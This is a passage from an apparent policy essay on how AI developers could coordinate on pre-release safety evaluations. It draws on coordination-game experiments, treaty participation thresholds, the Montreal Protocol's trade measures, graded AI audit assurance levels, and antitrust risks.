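|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | Fixed | 8 | 4.00 | 2.93 |
| 8 | Chosen | 10 | 6.85 | 6.27 |
| 24 | Fixed | 3 | 1.78 | 1.00 |
| 24 | Chosen | 3 | 6.83 | 5.41 |

These averages cover all the rounds, including the early ones when players were still learning. Nine of the ten groups of 8 that could choose partners reached a lowest effort of 7 within ten rounds. By then, almost everybody was interacting with everybody else again.

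Riedl and colleagues traced this to brief exclusions. Players hardly ever rejected somebody who had contributed at least as much as they had. When a partner's effort was lower than their own and the lowest among all their partners, they rejected that partner in the next round 38.5% of the time. These low contributors then raised their effort in about 72% of cases. Players who dropped a partner lost money in the short term slightly more than half the time.

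*Efficient Large‐Size Coordination Via Voluntary Group Formation* reports a similar result from a later experiment, in which players could leave and merge groups. Small groups formed and set a norm of maximum effort, and most communities ended up with large, efficient groups. The game paid larger groups more, so the small ones had a reason to merge.

Exclusion worked in the laboratory partly because a player without partners earned nothing, but an AI developer that leaves an evaluation pool keeps its customers and revenue. The players could also see everyone's past effort, including that of players they had rejected, whereas outsiders often don't know what access a developer has given. As in Weber's experiment, the low contributors stood to gain from a high common effort, but a developer that truly prefers 4 days might accept exclusion. One player in a group of 24 behaved somewhat like this,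 repeatedly choosing low efforts until some of the others permanently stopped interacting with them.

### Promises that wait for enough signatures

A participation threshold reassures willing developers because nobody has to act alone. In Weber's game, a player who chose 7 lost $0.30 if a colleague chose 1. If a promise to choose 7 counted only once everyone had made it, then without that promise from everyone, the player could choose 1 and earn $0.30.

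It can also discourage free-riding. In the earlier example with five identical developers, free-riding shrank the agreement to three members and total evaluation to 11 units. Suppose the agreement instead lapses unless all five stay. Leaving would then cut a developer's benefit from 12.5 to 4.5, so all five stay and provide 25 units. With a threshold of four, one developer can stay out and get a benefit of 16.5, but the other four each stay because leaving would cut their benefit from 9 to 4.5. Total evaluation is then 17 units.

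Carraro, Marchiori and Oreffice use a model of this kind in *Endogenous minimum participation in international environmental treaties* to explain why countries that expect to be tempted to free-ride still accept such rules. The threat to give up has to be believable, though. If one of five developers refuses, the other four would earn 9 each by going ahead anyway and only 4.5 by giving up, so a developer that expects them to go ahead has good reason to refuse.

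In *The Endogenous Formation of Coalitions to Provide Public Goods*, McEvoy, Cherry and Stranlund (2011) tested membership thresholds with groups of six over 20 rounds. Players voted on how many members an agreement needed, then decided whether to join. When the group did best with all six contributing, they chose a threshold of six in 86 of 120 votes, and everyone joined in 82 of those cases.

Results were worse when contributions beyond the third were useless. Players chose a threshold of three in 59 of 120 votes, but an agreement of exactly three members formed only 28 times. In the version with equal payoffs, each of the three members would have earned 13.5 and each outsider 23.5, compared with 10 for everyone without an agreement. Players who blocked the agreement therefore gave up 3.5, apparently to stop others from free-riding. The 120 rounds in each condition came from only six groups,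 so they are not independent tests. McEvoy similarly concludes in *Endogenous Minimum Participation in International Environmental Agreements* that fairness concerns can impede agreements that permit free-riding.

AI developers might feel this more strongly than the players did. They compete for the same customers, so a rival that benefits from the industry's better reputation while saving on evaluation gains a commercial advantage.

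A threshold also gives a veto to any developer whose share is needed to reach it. Suppose five developers account for 40%, 25%, 15%, 12% and 8% of all AI use, and a commitment takes effect only if its signatories account for at least two-thirds. The largest developer can block it, since the other four have only 60%. Lowering the threshold to 55% removes that veto, but if the largest developer refuses, all four others must sign, so even the developer with 8% can hold out for weaker terms. At 50%, the middle three could proceed without the smallest, since together they have 52%.

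The willing developers could set a fallback, such as a smaller agreement that starts if the full one has not taken effect within a year. This would weaken a holdout's bargaining position. Free-riders would also know that some evaluation will go ahead without them.

### The Montreal Protocol

The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which restricts chemicals that damage the ozone layer, combined a threshold with a penalty for staying out. The United Nations Environment Programme's *Article 16* sets out the threshold, which was at least 11 ratifications from parties that accounted for at least two-thirds of the world's estimated 1986 consumption of the chemicals. The treaty would take effect on 1 January 1989 if it met both conditions by then, and otherwise 90 days after it met them. It met them in time and took effect on 1 January.

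The consumption rule prevented 11 small countries from starting a treaty that did little for the ozone layer. The treaty could take effect without every country joining, although a group that used more than a third of the chemicals could have blocked it. Other countries could join at any time afterwards.

The treaty also restricted trade with countries that stayed out. UNEP's *Article 4* required members to ban imports of the chemicals from non-members within a year. Within three years, members had to list products that contained the chemicals, as a step toward banning those too. Within five years, they had to decide whether they could feasibly restrict products made with the chemicals but not containing them.

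Robert Reinstein, one of the American negotiators, explained the reasoning in an oral history from ADST, which collects diplomats' recollections. Refrigerators that used substitute chemicals cost more to make, so without trade restrictions, a country outside the treaty could have kept using the old chemicals and taken over the American refrigerator market. Reinstein wanted countries such as South Korea to see that they would not profit by staying out.

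He recalled that everybody joined in the end and "we never had to impose restrictions". That is probably an overstatement, because a later version of UNEP's *Article 4* dates the first import ban to 1 January 1990, when some countries had not yet joined. But the treaty eventually reached 197 parties, and a threat can work even if it is rarely carried out.

The trade measures probably don't deserve all the credit. Companies such as DuPont were already working on substitutes, and developing countries got a ten-year grace period, unless their use per person rose too high first. According to Brack, negotiators later disagreed about the relative importance of the trade measures' aims. *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* (Barrett, 2008) also warns that trade restrictions strong enough to enforce a climate treaty may lack credibility and legitimacy.

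An AI agreement could borrow both parts of the entry rule by requiring, say, three developers that together account for two-thirds of AI use. Its equivalent of the trade measures would have to come mainly from large customers refusing to buy unevaluated models. Industrialised countries made almost all of the ozone-damaging chemicals, so they could do without imports from elsewhere, but a pool of two AI developers might have to grow before anyone worried about being excluded.

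### Levels of assurance

Graded levels avoid the need for a single quality threshold. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels, AAL-1 to AAL-4, which describe how far a reader can rely on an audit. They do not grade the company's safety, so a thorough audit could reach a high level and still conclude the company was careless.

| Level | What the auditor can do | Recommended use |
|---|---|---|
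| AAL-1 | Assess mainly particular systems, relying heavily on the company's information | Starting point for frontier AI in general |
| AAL-2 | See more non-public information, rely less on the company's statements and examine more of the company | Near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
| AAL-3 | Take fewer assumptions for granted across systems, processes and risks | Research and early pilots |
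| AAL-4 | Rule out significant deception by the company | Research and, later, pilots |

One developer can stop at AAL-1 while another goes on to AAL-2, and readers can see the difference. Anthropic's three access tiers, by contrast, sort evaluators by how much Anthropic lets them see and publish. Brundage and colleagues also want audit reports to have a standard structure and to state the conditions under which their conclusions hold. If a company changes its model enough to break those conditions, the affected findings should lapse, so that a developer could not earn a high level once and advertise it for years.

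Levels can also encourage developers to do only enough testing to reach a grade. Suppose a scheme awarded grades at 5 and 15 days of testing. The developer that would have accepted 20 days might cut back to 15, and the one that would have accepted 10 might cut back to 5, while the third might go up from 4 to 5. Total testing would then fall from 34 days to 25. This would happen only if the developers cared more about the grade than about what they would learn from the extra days, which is more likely if the grade brings in customers.

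Few customers, insurers or investors were probably paying for a higher assurance level yet. The best practice in January 2026 reached only AAL-1, so buyers had hardly any AAL-2 audits to choose between. Brundage and colleagues listed stronger incentives among the things that most urgently needed to be created. California's new law offers some legal benefit for having an audit, but not a greater benefit for a deeper one.

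The incentive may be slow to develop. An insurer that excludes damage caused by AI, for example, has no reason to offer a discount to a company with a better audit. Brundage and colleagues therefore want governments to approve or reject insurers' outstanding requests for such exclusions. They also want governments to require explicit cover for AI risks from the AI companies they buy from, and to include audits in purchasing rules, with stricter requirements in areas such as health and defence.

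Customers and investors would also have to distinguish an audit's level from its findings, or they would punish companies for allowing deeper tests. A lower insurance premium for AAL-2 than for AAL-1, or a large contract that specified the higher level, would be good evidence of a reward.

### The riskiest developer may stay outside

The developer that most needs evaluation may be the least likely to join. Its models will go unchecked whether the others start without it or wait for it, but waiting leaves everyone else's models unchecked too. Evaluators can still test whatever it releases to the public.

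The more serious danger is that a developer outside the group takes business from the members. If members test for 20 days before each release and the outsider tests for 4, it can launch an equally good model 16 days sooner. Customers who switch then end up with a less carefully tested model, as refrigerator buyers might have switched to the cheaper, more harmful product. This danger is small if members can test early versions while they finish the model, but larger if the tests can begin only when the model is complete.

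Purchasing conditions or a legal duty could reduce the outsider's advantage. Under the Montreal Protocol, members could exempt a non-member from the import bans if they found that it complied with the controls and had submitted data to prove it. Reinstein remembered Colombia as the only country to which this applied. A government buying AI could similarly accept an equivalent evaluation from a developer outside the pool, so the developer would have to be evaluated but wouldn't have to join.

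### Early rules may favour the founders

The first members write rules that later members must follow, and they may write them to suit themselves. In the ozone negotiations, for example, European negotiators wanted to limit only the production of the chemicals. European companies exported about 40% of what they produced, so they could have met a limit by cutting exports while still supplying their customers at home. American negotiators wanted to limit consumption, measured as production plus imports minus exports. Reinstein and a European counterpart eventually worked out a compromise that limited both.

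Reinstein also described the talks as partly a contest between companies that were ready to sell substitutes and companies that were not. Developing countries were largely absent from Montreal and took part only when the treaty's first amendment came up in London in 1990. The parties went on to amend the founders' text several times.

In AI, the founding developers could favour themselves by choosing a protocol that suits their own models or by booking the best evaluators for years. They could also demand so many security staff or so much paperwork that a small developer could not afford to join. An open invitation would not help much if the entry conditions kept developers out.

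An independent administrator could publish the conditions, decide on applications and review the rules at fixed intervals, so that no founder votes on a competitor's admission. Brundage and colleagues propose a nonprofit "auditor of auditors" that could revoke an auditor's accreditation. The government would give final approval to its standards. The nonprofit would not choose a pool's members, but a pool that relied on its standards would have less room to write its own.

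### Competition law

Rivals that agree on common terms or shut out a competitor may also break competition law. In the United States, the Sherman Act bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. European Union law has a similar ban but exempts some agreements that bring benefits and give consumers a fair share of them.

A safety motive alone does not make an agreement lawful. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the US Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from dangerous work. In an earlier case about product testing, *Radiant Burners v. Peoples Gas* (1961), the court allowed a manufacturer's complaint to go ahead. The manufacturer alleged that a gas industry association had refused to approve its burner after tests influenced by its competitors, and that gas companies then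 would not supply gas for it.

The legal risk depends largely on what the developers agree to do. Publishing how long each evaluation lasted restricts competition very little. A common minimum of 20 days is riskier because it can affect when products reach the market. If the developers promised that none would release a model until all had finished testing, they would be coordinating their launches. An agreement to cut off a non-member's supplies or customers would probably carry the greatest legal risk, although it comes closest to the exclusion that worked in Riedl and colleagues' experiment.

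An independent administrator lowers some of these risks. It can receive each developer's secrets without passing them to the others, much as METR wrote a private report for each company in its pilot. It can also apply the same published criteria to every applicant. But developers that write restrictive terms together have still made an agreement, even if someone else administers it.

Government sponsorship can help more, depending on its form. Companies aren't exempt from competition law just because an official invites them to a meeting or a president signs a pledge with them. A legislature can grant an exemption or require the testing by law, in which case the companies don't need to agree on it. A government can also set conditions on its own purchases as a customer, so the rivals don't have to organise a boycott.

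Developers in the United States can also ask the Department of Justice for a business review letter, which states whether the department currently intends to challenge a proposed arrangement. They would first have to describe the arrangement in some detail, including who could join, what information they would share and what would happen to a developer that refused.
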